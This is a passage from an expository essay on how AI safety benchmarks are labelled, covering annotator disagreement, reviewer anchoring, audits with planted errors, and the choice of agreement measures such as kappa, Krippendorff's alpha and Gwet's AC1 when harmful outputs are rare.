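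A larger set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers, reprints one of the conversations. The chatbot asks whether the user will be okay, the user says they are fine, and the chatbot ends by saying that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. It isn't obvious how a rater should rate this conversation.

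In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations. One expert gave each label and a pool of five verified it. The majority of raters disagreed with the expert label on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The harm rate would therefore be 26 percentage points higher with the experts' labels than with the majority's.

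The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so some of this disagreement may come from their knowing the policy better rather than from a difference in values. The scoring rule adds noise too. A rating counts as "unsafe" if the rater answers "yes" to any of 16 questions, so a rater who wrongly answers "yes" to each question 1% of the time, at random, will mark about 15% of safe replies unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design.

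In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) attempted some of that work on the same 350 conversations. For each rater, they fitted a simple set of rules that predicted which replies that person would call unsafe, then compared those rules with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task, which was to judge the reply alone, and marked safe replies unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy was unclear about both cases.

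Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later spoke kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age causes the difference, and they acknowledge that an unclear policy is often hard to distinguish from a difference in values.

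Demographic differences of this kind may explain less than one would expect. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, most of them borderline, from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts of middling to high harm. Raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% once the analysis allowed traits to act in combination. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that the design limits how much traits can explain, because most of the variation lies between prompts. Even so, a team probably can't capture the spread of opinion by hiring one person from each demographic group.

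### Asking annotators to comment

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, studied what annotators write when they can explain their ratings. They recruited 637 people of varied age, gender and ethnicity, who each reviewed about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. The annotators rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it, ticked reasons, and left 5,372 optional comments.

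One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Among the reasons annotators ticked for the resulting image, "violent" appears 28 times and "not harmful" 4 times. A commenter said the image could look violent to some people, but the description says the red is paint. The comment shows, as the tally alone does not, that at least part of this disagreement is about whether annotators should consider the prompt when judging the image, which a one-sentence guideline could settle.

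Annotators consistently rated harm to others higher than harm to themselves. If a task asks only whether something is "harmful", two people with the same opinion can give different answers because one is thinking of harm to herself and the other of harm to a stranger.

The comments are not a fair sample of what annotators thought, because they accompany only about 17% of the ratings and a third of the annotators wrote none. Wang and colleagues also argue that annotators apply moral concerns that the guidelines omit, including purity, which is related to disgust. The comments themselves are better evidence for this than the paper's counts of such concerns, which rely on a language model that classified the comments. In a test on Reddit posts, human annotators had given the purity label to only 31% of the posts that the model flagged for purity.

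### 143 disputed labels

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) used annotators with ample expertise, so it helps address a possible defence of single labels, that crowds disagree because they lack expertise. The benchmark tests for harms to disabled people, such as pity, or cooking instructions that would burn a blind user. Three models each received 175 prompts, producing 525 responses in total. Two of four annotators, all with lived experience of disability, labelled each response without knowing which model had produced it.

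The two annotators disagreed on 143 responses (27%), and their average kappa was 0.31. Kappa was lowest for pity, at 0.09, and erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters), at 0.18. Kim and colleagues argue that agreement was low because disabled people themselves disagree about these harms, not because the guidelines were vague, since the same guidelines produced much better agreement on physical harm and stereotyping.

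That doesn't quite follow, because guidelines can be clear about physical harm and vague about pity. The figure for pity also rests on only 33 responses, and kappa can be low just because harmful responses are rare. A separate task supports the argument better. All four annotators rated the prompts rather than the responses, and the categories each rated most harmful matched that person's own experience of disability. All three authors were also annotators, so outsiders who had only the guidelines might have disagreed even more.

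A fifth person settled the disputes, labelling 57 responses harmful and 86 safe. Among the 382 responses on which the annotators had agreed, the harm rate was 17.5%. With the adjudicated responses included, it rose to 23.6%. The rise doesn't show that the annotators had missed harm. The lower figure just leaves out the disputed responses, 40% of which the adjudicator judged harmful. Other ways of counting them give very different rates, which follow from Kim and colleagues' own counts:

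| Treatment of the 143 disputed responses | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| All safe | 12.8% |
| Left out | 17.5% |
| As the adjudicator decided | 23.6% |
| Each counted as half harmful | 26.4% |
| All harmful | 40.0% |

The adjudicator was experienced in red teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) but had no lived experience of disability. According to Kim and colleagues, the adjudicator flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the harm. A different adjudicator could easily have produced a higher rate. The three models ranked in the same order with and without the disputed responses, so the disputes affect the absolute rate much more than the ranking.

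### The prescriptive reply

Supporters of written rules can point to a benchmark whose annotators rarely disagreed. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 prompts for *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* on subjects such as suicide, child abuse and bomb-making. They collected 3,000 responses by giving each prompt to 15 models, with and without an added instruction to be safe. Three trained annotators labelled every response and were told to apply the guidelines rather than their own beliefs. All three agreed on 2,750 responses (92%), and Fleiss' kappa was 0.83.

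When asked how to make a bomb, one model replied that you mix a few chemicals together. Vidgen and colleagues counted this response as not unsafe because, although the model had complied, nobody could use the answer. They concede that this is a subjective judgment. Some people would surely call any willing answer to that question unsafe, and a descriptive benchmark would record their view. The team instead made that decision for everyone in its guidelines, after several rounds of testing them on edge cases.

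Easy cases must explain some of the high agreement. Vidgen and colleagues call their prompts "simple and clear-cut", and annotators need little guidance to see that a flat refusal to explain bomb-making is safe. It's hard to tell how much they explain, because no comparison group labelled the same responses without the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues did have such a group, and found that detailed guidelines raised agreement on the same posts by about 20 percentage points. But the *DisaBench* annotators also had guidelines, and still disagreed on more than a quarter of responses. The most likely explanation is that guidelines produce agreement when they settle the cases that come up, and it is much easier to write guidelines that do this for bomb-making than for pity.

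How split votes are counted also affects the harm rate less in *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* than in *DisaBench*. Requiring all three annotators to say "unsafe", instead of just one, would lower the rate in *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* by 8 percentage points. Requiring both annotators instead of one in *DisaBench* lowers it by 27 points.

### What each aim requires

A prescriptive benchmark needs evidence that people given only the written rule apply it the same way, at least on a subsample. One final label per response is then enough. Whoever writes the rule makes the value judgements, and Röttger and colleagues count it as an advantage that others can read the rule and object to it.

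A descriptive benchmark needs many raters for each response, because it estimates what share of people would call the response unsafe. Suppose the true share is 30%. Two randomly chosen raters will both accept the response 49% of the time, both reject it 9% of the time, and disagree 42% of the time, which gives estimates of 0%, 100% and 50%. With five raters, the 95% margin is about 40 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 80 raters, and 10,000 labels then cover only 125 responses. Röttger and colleagues likewise say that a representative picture takes dozens of raters per item, if not hundreds, and the raters have to come from the population whose views the benchmark claims to represent.

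If disagreement about harm is information, the benchmark should report the spread of raters' judgments, because a majority vote gives the same label to a response that 45% of raters call unsafe and one that 5% call unsafe.

None of this helps a team with one annotator and a reviewer. If opinions about harm vary, the labels record one person's opinion, which the reviewer may well share. The prescriptive aim is better suited to a benchmark that grades models against a fixed threshold, because the grade has to mean the same thing whoever did the labelling.

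### Carelessness, ambiguity and values

With two labels per response, a team can count disagreements but can't explain them. For example, if the guidelines don't mention scripts, annotator A might mark the refusal that ends with a fraud script, given as a warning, "unsafe" while annotator B marks it "not unsafe". The labels would be the same whether B skimmed the response, read every word and decided that a warning doesn't count, or believes that the public is better off knowing exactly how scams work.

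Oesterling and colleagues stress that different causes of disagreement need different remedies. Carelessness calls for training and quality control, an ambiguous rule needs to be redrafted, and a difference in values requires a decision about whose views should count. Having a third annotator break the tie would produce a final label without showing which remedy the team needs.

Having B label the response again some weeks later would help. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that self-consistency is especially useful where people are expected to disagree. Two people may have different favourite ice cream flavours, but each should name the same flavour twice. A written reason helps with the cases that repetition can't separate:

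| Why B accepted the script | B's label some weeks later | B's likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| A momentary slip | Often changes | B can't defend the label |
| A habit of skimming | Stays the same | Mentions the refusal but not the script |
| An ambiguous rule | Usually stays the same | Says that a warning doesn't count |
| A difference in values | Stays the same | Says that publishing the script does more good than harm |

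*VariErr NLI* (2024) combines both methods, though its task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, is unrelated to safety. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a reason for each label. Two months later, they judged the pooled labels and reasons under blinded conditions. A label counts as an error if the annotators who gave it no longer accept their own reasons for it. The remaining labels can count as real variation, even when they conflict.

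The reasons annotators give are not fully reliable evidence. Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision and may make up a justification afterwards. An apparently principled objection can also be a failure to apply the rule. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations on which most human annotators disagreed with most language models about the label. Some annotators had flagged death threats with no identifiable target, or political criticism of public figures, without working through the written definition. The paper favours labelling by language models, and it interprets these cases on the assumption that the written definition is correct.

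Annotators can also differ when their labels match. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of its sentence-comparison data, annotators who gave the same label understood the text differently. If A had also accepted the fraud script, but on principle, the two labels would match. A clearer rule might then change A's label, but it wouldn't stop B from skimming.

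Collecting this evidence for a subsample takes fairly little time. Suppose a team has 500 responses labelled twice and finds 40 disagreements. It can mix those 40 with 40 responses on which the annotators agreed, so that neither annotator knows which ones are in dispute. A few weeks later, it can ask both annotators to label all 80 again and give a one-sentence reason for each label. At two minutes a response, this takes each annotator less than three hours.

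## Whether a reviewer who sees the label finds wrong labels

The case for one annotator and a reviewer depends on the reviewer finding wrong labels. The number of labels the reviewer changes is poor evidence of this, as a simple model shows. Let e be the first annotator's error rate, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct labels that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then

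share of labels changed = ed + (1 − e)f

share of labels still wrong = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the reviewer never changes a correct label, so f is 0, and changes 2% of all the labels. If the annotator got 10% wrong and the reviewer caught a fifth of those, 8% of the finished labels are wrong. If the annotator got 2% wrong and the reviewer caught them all, none of the finished labels are wrong. The team can't tell these cases apart from the change rate alone. For the same reason, the fact that reviewers changed 0.5% of the safe-or-unsafe labels in *ATBench* doesn't show how many are still wrong.

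A reviewer can also make the labels worse. With e at 1%, d at 50% and f at 1.5%, the reviewer again changes about 2% of the labels, but the error rate rises from 1% to about 2%. Review reduces errors only if ed is larger than (1 − e)f. This is harder when the first annotator is accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct labels to spoil.

A format check never looks at the response, so its d is close to zero for errors of judgement.

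### Anchoring

Anchoring is people's tendency to move their judgments towards a value they have already seen. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

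An annotator's label is much more informative than a random number, so it is often sensible for a reviewer to defer to it. But seeing the label also changes how the reviewer works. Someone labelling from scratch has to consider each option, whereas a reviewer can first ask whether the given label is acceptable and consider others only if it isn't. Survey researchers call this "dependent verification" and suggest that people accept wrong labels partly because accepting takes less effort and partly because they trust whoever supplied the label.

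*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured the effect in grammatical annotation. For each word in a sentence, an annotator marks which other word it depends on and how, for example as its subject or object. The annotators were five MIT students who had trained for two months and then done this work together for another five months.

The first experiment used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, Berzak and colleagues assigned the students roles at random. One student annotated the sentence from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two others each reviewed the output of a different parser, a program that does the same task. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels. To approve a word, they had to delete a mark beside it, which was meant to stop them from skipping words.

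Reviewers accepted 94.81% of their colleagues' labels. In a separate experiment with 300 newspaper sentences, two students who annotated independently agreed on only 88.32%. The gap is only suggestive evidence of anchoring, because the texts also differed. The newspaper sentences were longer on average, and the students had spent months practising on learners' essays.

The parsers provide a better test, because everyone worked on the same sentences. The reviews produced three answer keys for the 360 sentences, and Berzak and colleagues scored both parsers against each key:

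| Answer key | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, reviewed | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| Turbo output, reviewed | 89.16% | 84.86% |
| RBG output, reviewed | 84.42% | 87.87% |

The parsers do equally well against the human-based key. But each parser beats the other by an average of 3.88 percentage points on the key that came from its own output. Because the roles were random, differences between students can't easily explain this gap. It probably arises because reviewers accepted labels they would not have chosen themselves.

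Each parser also scored higher on the key based on the other parser's output than on the human-based key, by 2.47 points on average. The parsers share some tendencies, and reviewers seem to have accepted those too. This figure is harder to interpret, because the human-based key also came from a review and presumably kept some of the first student's mistakes.

A bias towards the visible label would do little harm if that label were as good as the alternative. To check, the fifth student ranked the competing labels for each sentence without knowing where they came from. When a reviewer had approved a label that differed from the human-based key and that only one parser had proposed, the judges preferred the human-based label 74% to 85% of the time, depending on the parser and the type of label. When both parsers had proposed the approved label, the judges preferred the human-based one only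 52% to 58% of the time.

The scores also give an upper limit on d. If the human-based key is right, 17.7% of the Turbo parser's labels were wrong. Reviewers changed 10.8% of its labels, so they corrected at most 61% of the errors. The same calculation for the RBG parser gives at most 68%. These limits are approximate because the key also contains mistakes, but experienced reviewers who had to mark every word still seem to have missed many of the errors.

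### What review achieved

In the newspaper experiment, two students annotated each sentence independently, and then two others each reviewed one of the annotations. Agreement between the two versions rose from 88.32% to 90.33% after review. Nobody saw both versions, so the rise probably comes from corrected mistakes. The reviewed versions still differed on 9.67% of words. If each word has one correct analysis, at least 4.8% of the reviewed labels must be wrong.

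A safety team could copy this design on a subsample by giving the second annotator's labels to a separate reviewer. The team could then measure how often the two sets of labels agree before and after review.

Having two reviewers check the same first labels is less informative, because they will also agree when both leave the same wrong label alone. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech labels when they worked from scratch, and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. Some of the rise may be a real improvement, since the experimenters also found the corrected labels more accurate.

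### Errors that need the written rules

Some errors are much easier for a reviewer to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker decided whether the claim was correct. The researchers, not an AI, had chosen the claims and planted errors in some of them. They scored each worker on seven tables, four of which had a wrong claim.

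| Planted error | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong cell of the table | About 77% |
| A number that broke the written rules | 31% |

Workers could see the rules at the bottom of every screen, and most still accepted a number that broke them. Wrong safety labels often break a rule too. For example, a reviewer who sees a fraud script accepted as a warning will object only if they remember the any-unsafe-part rule. If 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong and reviewers catch 31% of the errors, they will change about 3% of the labels and leave about 7% wrong.

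Workers also rejected correct claims. Recognising one of these claims as correct required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers accepted the claim, so f was 79% for that item.

These rates come from a few tables and from workers without special training, so they aren't reliable estimates of how a safety team's own reviewers would perform. Beck, Eckman and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't separate mistakes caused by anchoring from those workers might have made anyway because the task was difficult.

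The study did test some ways of running a review. Half of the workers had to enter the right number whenever they rejected a claim, and they rejected fewer claims, both wrong and correct. Beck, Eckman and colleagues suggest that where this is a problem, one group should judge the labels and another should correct them. In a safety benchmark with two labels, a correction takes no extra work, but requiring a written justification for every change may discourage changes. The study also offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers, which made no clear difference.

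Workers with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. The researchers did not assign those views, so other differences between workers may explain the result. Still, the result is a reason to be wary when a reviewer is very confident in the first annotator.

Anchoring also varies between tasks. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had at least 11 people say what kind of object was in a marked part of a photograph, with one answer already proposed. For a small set of objects, they also collected answers without a proposal. Showing the proposal raised the share of people who chose it by 16.8 points for kitchen objects and 4.5 points for animals, but lowered it by 1.8 points in a set of street scenes. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the variation to how ambiguous the objects look. If they are right, seeing the label should influence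 reviewers little when the response is a flat refusal to explain bomb-making, and a lot when it is unclear whether the response is pitying.

### When a visible label helps

Anchoring pulls people towards correct labels as well as wrong ones. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 students to sort German tweets by their attitude to government measures against the pandemic. (This is not the Beck who studied emissions tables.) Seven students worked without help, seven saw suggestions from a language model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets, and seven saw suggestions from a model that learned from their own answers as they worked.

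Students given the fixed model's suggestions accepted about 73% of them in the first round and 72% in the second, so they didn't become more trusting with time. Their corrections included changing 99 tweets from "comment" to "unrelated", often where the tweet used a word like "measures" in another sense. One student who saw the updating suggestions accepted almost all of them in under a second each, and the researchers removed that student's labels.

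On 60 tweets with known expert labels, students were right 71% of the time without suggestions, 91% with suggestions from the fixed model, and 83% with suggestions from the updating one. This is decent evidence that novices do better when they see a good label. A team with an expert annotator and a less experienced reviewer may therefore get better final labels by showing the reviewer the expert's label.

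But the 60 tweets were among the 200 that the model had trained on, and 97% of the fixed model's suggestions for them were right. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 97%, so the students' changes made these labels worse overall. In terms of the model above, e was 3% and the share still wrong was 9%, so f was between about 6% and 9%. These tweets had too few wrong suggestions to give a useful estimate of d. On the other tweets the students rejected many more suggestions, but those tweets had no expert labels, so it's hard to say how many of the rejections were right.

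### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also review labels, and the earlier label affects its answers too. Kapetanovic and colleagues used messages from a commercial system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow their approved purpose. People had labelled each of 441 messages as compliant, drifting from that purpose or prohibited. An automatic classifier had misclassified 222 of them, and the researchers asked GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to judge these again.

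Without any information about the earlier attempt, GPT-4.1 gave the right label for 21.62% of the 222 messages. When the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, this fell to 11.26%. That prompt also contained an attempt number and a note that this was a revision, so the label may not be the only cause of the drop. However, the revision note by itself made little difference, as GPT-4.1 still gave the right label for 22.97% of the messages.

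The researchers also took 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly and inserted a wrong label into the prompt. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those (10.18%). A warning to disregard the earlier information removed the average loss of accuracy on these messages. But GPT-4.1 still corrected fewer real errors when it saw the label with the warning (22.52%) than when it saw no label (29.73%). Leaving the label out of the prompt is simpler and safer than adding a warning.

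These results come from one model and one dataset, and they provide little evidence of how large the effect is in people. Even without seeing the classifier's label, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as the classifier on 65.77% of the 222 messages. Hiding the first label doesn't help when a reviewer, whether a person or a model, makes the same mistake independently.

### Audits that ask "correct or incorrect?"

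Many datasets come with an audit in which people check a sample of labels and report how many are correct. Unless the auditors record their own labels before seeing the existing ones, they are reviewing with the label visible, and the share they call correct is an acceptance rate.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large training set of images, user requests and model responses. AI models gave each item one of five safety levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, and assigned a harm category to all but the clearly safe items. The paper reports that human reviewers checked 4,500 items and found 94.3% correct. A reader could easily take that figure as the accuracy of the safety levels.

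The appendix describes a different check. Reviewers looked at 100 images from each of 15 harm categories, with one request and one response per image. They judged whether these matched the assigned category, whether the request related to the image, and whether the response addressed the request. They needed to know the category to make the first judgment, so that label was visible. They did not check the five-level safety label. The team used the findings to improve the data before the final construction pass, so the 94.3% applies to an earlier version of the dataset.

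Even as a measure of the categories, the figure depends on how many errors the reviewers caught. Suppose every rejected item had a wrong category. Then about 7% of the categories were wrong if the reviewers caught 77% of the errors, and about 18% were wrong if they caught 31%.

A later study in the same paper is a better guide to how far the safety levels can be trusted. Five people each assigned a level to 600 items, and their most common choice matched the original level exactly for 52.5% of the items and was within one level for 83.8%. The gap between the earlier study's 94.3% and this 52.5% doesn't measure anchoring, because the studies used different samples and questions, and exact agreement on five levels is hard.

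Wang, Zhu and colleagues also asked people which of two items was riskier, or whether the risk was the same. When the dataset placed the two items at different levels, the answers matched its order 71% of the time. A comparison like this can test an ordered scale without asking anyone to approve a label.

### Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches

A team can estimate d by planting errors. It chooses items whose correct labels it has settled carefully, reverses some of the labels, and mixes all of these items into the reviewer's normal work. Suppose it plants 100 errors and leaves another 400 of the settled labels correct. The reviewer corrects 70 of the planted errors and wrongly changes 4 of the correct labels, so d is about 70% and f about 1%. If c is the share of ordinary labels that the reviewer changes, the first annotator's error rate is

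e = (c − f) / (d − f)

If c is 3%, the error rate is 2.9% before review and about 1.8% after it. Slightly more than half of the labels that are wrong after review were correct until the reviewer changed them.

The estimate of e is sensitive to f. Four mistakes in 400 labels are compatible with a true f from about 0.4% to 2.5%, and over that range the estimate of e falls from 3.7% to 0.7%, so it helps to include many correct labels among the test items. The team also has to correct the planted errors before releasing the benchmark.

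A bigger problem is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If a team reverses labels at random, many of its errors will be absurd, such as a flat refusal marked "unsafe". Real errors tend to occur in responses that look safe until the last paragraph. Suppose reviewers catch 82% of planted errors but only 31% of real ones, and f is 0. With a change rate of 3%, the team would estimate that 3.7% of the original labels were wrong, when the true figure was 9.7%. Penquitt and colleagues found a similar problem in image datasets, where automated methods that had done well at finding artificial label errors struggled with real ones.

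Teams can reduce this problem by planting real annotator mistakes, such as those found in an earlier round of double labelling, but this still leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Reviewers may also be more careful if they know about the test, although Beck, Eckman and colleagues found no clear change in workers' performance after they started with three wrong claims in a row.

The other approach is to have the reviewer label some items before seeing the first label. Suppose a team randomly splits 1,000 responses in half. In one half, the reviewer sees the first label as usual and changes 10 of 500 (2%). In the other half, the reviewer labels without seeing the first label and disagrees with the first annotator on 45 of 500 (9%). Some of those 45 disagreements are the reviewer's mistakes, so a third person decides which label is right without knowing who gave it, and finds that the first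 annotator was wrong on 25.

The first annotator's error rate is then at least 5%. The normal review corrected at most 2% of labels, so d is no more than about 40%. This figure is rough because the counts are small, but it is based on real errors rather than invented ones. Blind labelling takes about as much work as any other second label. If the reviewer had no part in the first annotator's decisions, the blind half can also serve as an independently double-labelled subsample.

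A second label, even a blind one, can't reveal mistakes that both people make, such as not reading past a refusal. A team that suspects a particular shared mistake can test for it by planting errors. It might write 20 responses that open with a refusal but end with a usable script, label them "not unsafe", and count how many the reviewer corrects.

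## Which agreement measure to use when harmful outputs are rare

Suppose 95% of a model's outputs are safe. Two annotators who label everything safe will agree on 100% of the outputs and find none of the harmful ones. If one annotator labels everything safe and the other labels every output correctly, they still agree on 95%. Nearly all of the agreement comes from safe outputs, so percent agreement is poor evidence that annotators can recognise harm.

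*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this from a test of LLM judges on the same responses in six languages. One judge, Command-A, labelled each response as a refusal or not. Its labels matched across languages 99.89% of the time for 300 responses about regulated advice and automated decisions, and 95.97% of the time for 56 responses to prompts about violence and other crimes. But Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, was 0.00 for the first group and 0.91 for the second.

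The first group contained almost no refusals. A single stray "refusal" among the 1,800 answers would produce both the 99.89% and the 0.00. Command-A may be very good at recognising refusals in that kind of response, but the group contains too few refusals to test this well.

### The 1,050-pair audit

One audit shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to label 41,944 prompt-response pairs. To check the judge, two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103, and they agreed on 972 pairs (92.57%).

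These totals determine the full table. If both annotators marked x pairs harmful, the first marked 161 − x alone and the second marked 103 − x alone. These add up to the 78 disagreements, so x is 93.

| Derived from the published totals | Annotator 2: harmful | Annotator 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| Annotator 1: safe | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

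Expected agreement is (161 × 103 + 889 × 947) / 1,050² = 0.779, so kappa is (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779) = 0.664, the value Mishra and colleagues report.

Specific agreement separates the two labels. With a for the pairs both marked harmful, d for the pairs both marked safe, and b and c for the disagreements,

harmful: 2a / (2a + b + c) = 186 / 264 = 0.70

safe: 2d / (2d + b + c) = 1,758 / 1,836 = 0.96

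If one annotator has marked a pair harmful, there is on average a 70% chance that the other did too, far below 92.57%.

The first annotator also labelled 15.3% of the outputs harmful, while the second labelled 9.8% of the same outputs harmful. Of the outputs they disagreed on, 68 were labelled harmful only by the first annotator and 10 only by the second. Two equally strict annotators would split their disagreements about evenly. The first annotator agreed with 90% of the second's harmful labels, but the second agreed with only 58% of the first's. The two seem to recognise the same clear cases but judge borderline ones differently, which a better rule for borderline responses might fix.

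### How prevalence and bias affect kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, gave the problem its usual name, the kappa paradoxes. The better-known paradox is the prevalence effect. If the audit's 78 disagreements stayed the same and only the mix of the 972 agreements changed, percent agreement would remain 92.57%, but kappa would be 0.85 with 486 harmful and 486 safe agreements and 0.18 with 10 harmful and 962 safe.

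The LLM judge flagged 15.5% of the audited pairs but only 3.66% of the whole corpus, so the audit sample was heavily enriched with harmful-looking responses. If the sample was otherwise random, the published agreement figures between the judge and the two annotators allow a rough correction. At the corpus's flag rate, the annotators would agree on 95% to 97% of pairs, more than in the audit, but kappa would be between 0.46 and 0.65. A team shouldn't quote the kappa from an enriched sample as if it applied to the whole benchmark.

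Kappa can be higher when one annotator uses a label more often than the other, a difference this literature calls bias. Suppose two annotators label 100 outputs, agree that 10 are harmful and 70 are safe, and disagree on 20. If each marks 10 of the disputed outputs harmful, both have a harm rate of 20% and kappa is 0.38. If one annotator marks all 20 harmful, kappa rises to 0.41, even though their harm rates are now 30% and 10%.

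This effect is tiny in the audit. Kappa was 0.664, and it would have been 0.662 if the 78 disagreements had split evenly. Readers therefore can't tell from kappa that one annotator labelled 56% more outputs harmful than the other, so both annotators' harm rates have to be reported with it.

The unequal totals limit how high kappa can go. Even if the first annotator had agreed with all 103 of the second's harmful labels, 58 disagreements would remain and kappa would be 0.75. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) suggests reporting this maximum to help interpret kappa. A large gap between the maximum and 1 points to a difference in how strict the annotators are.

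### Alpha, AC1 and adjusted kappa

The main alternatives to kappa have the same form and differ in p_e, the agreement that they expect by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha pools the labels of all annotators. It is usually written as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed share of disagreements and D_e is the chance that two labels drawn from the pool differ. In the audit the pool holds 2,100 labels, of which 264 are harmful. D_o is 0.074 and D_e is 0.220, so alpha is 0.662. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label everything, but they differ slightly, because kappa keeps each annotator's harm rate separate. Alpha's practical advantage is that it can handle more than two annotators and missing labels.

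Gwet's AC1 assumes that labels agree by chance only when annotators guess. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) argues that people guess only when they are unsure. The share of labels they guess is unknown, so he estimates it as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average harm rate. This estimate is 1 when the labels split evenly, as they would if everyone guessed, and 0 when all labels are the same. Random guesses agree half the time, so the expected chance agreement, p_e, is 2p(1 − p). In the audit, p is 12.6%, p_e is 0.22 and AC1 is 0.905.

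The prevalence-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, fixes p_e at 0.5 regardless of the data. For two labels it reduces to 2p_o − 1, which is 0.851 here. It depends only on p_o, so it is percent agreement on a different scale.

A useful test is to ask what each measure would show if the annotators had picked their 161 and 103 harmful pairs at random, without reading anything:

| Measure | The audit | Expected from random picks |
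|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92.6% | 77.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.66 | About 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Adjusted kappa | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Specific agreement, harmful | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Specific agreement, safe | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Two people who labelled the outputs without reading them would get an AC1 of 0.72, which is higher than the actual labellers' kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) points out that both AC1 and the adjusted kappa can be well above zero for labels assigned this way. The formulas are correct, but a reader who expects zero to mean "no better than chance" will misread the scores.

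The last two rows show that random picks would already give 0.87 agreement on safe outputs, so the observed 0.96 is less impressive than it looks. Correcting the specific agreement for chance with the kappa formula, using unrounded figures, gives 0.664 for both safe and harmful outputs. Kappa is therefore already the chance-corrected agreement on each.

### Does kappa punish rare categories?

Critics of kappa say it gives annotators too little credit for agreeing when harmful outputs are rare. An annotator may mark 95% of outputs safe because 95% of them are safe, yet kappa treats that habit as a source of lucky agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls this assumption an "always guess" model and notes that critics find it unrealistic. Trained annotators don't guess every label, so this is a fair objection to calling kappa's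 expected agreement (p_e) "chance".

Gwet's own example shows how AC1 can mislead when harmful outputs are rare. Two raters classify 125 people and agree on 118, all in the common category. One rater puts two people in the rare category, and the other puts five different people there. Agreement is 94.4%, and Gwet says one would expect the raters' reliability to be high. AC1 is 0.94 and kappa is −0.02. If the rare category were "harmful", the raters would not have agreed on a single harmful output, despite the high AC1.

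Gwet's AC1 also assumes that an annotator who guesses is equally likely to pick either label, which fits safety annotation poorly. Under guidelines like those of MLCommons, "not unsafe" is the default label, so tired or unsure annotators will tend to choose it. Two annotators who both skim will therefore agree far more than half the time, and AC1 will count most of that agreement as genuine.

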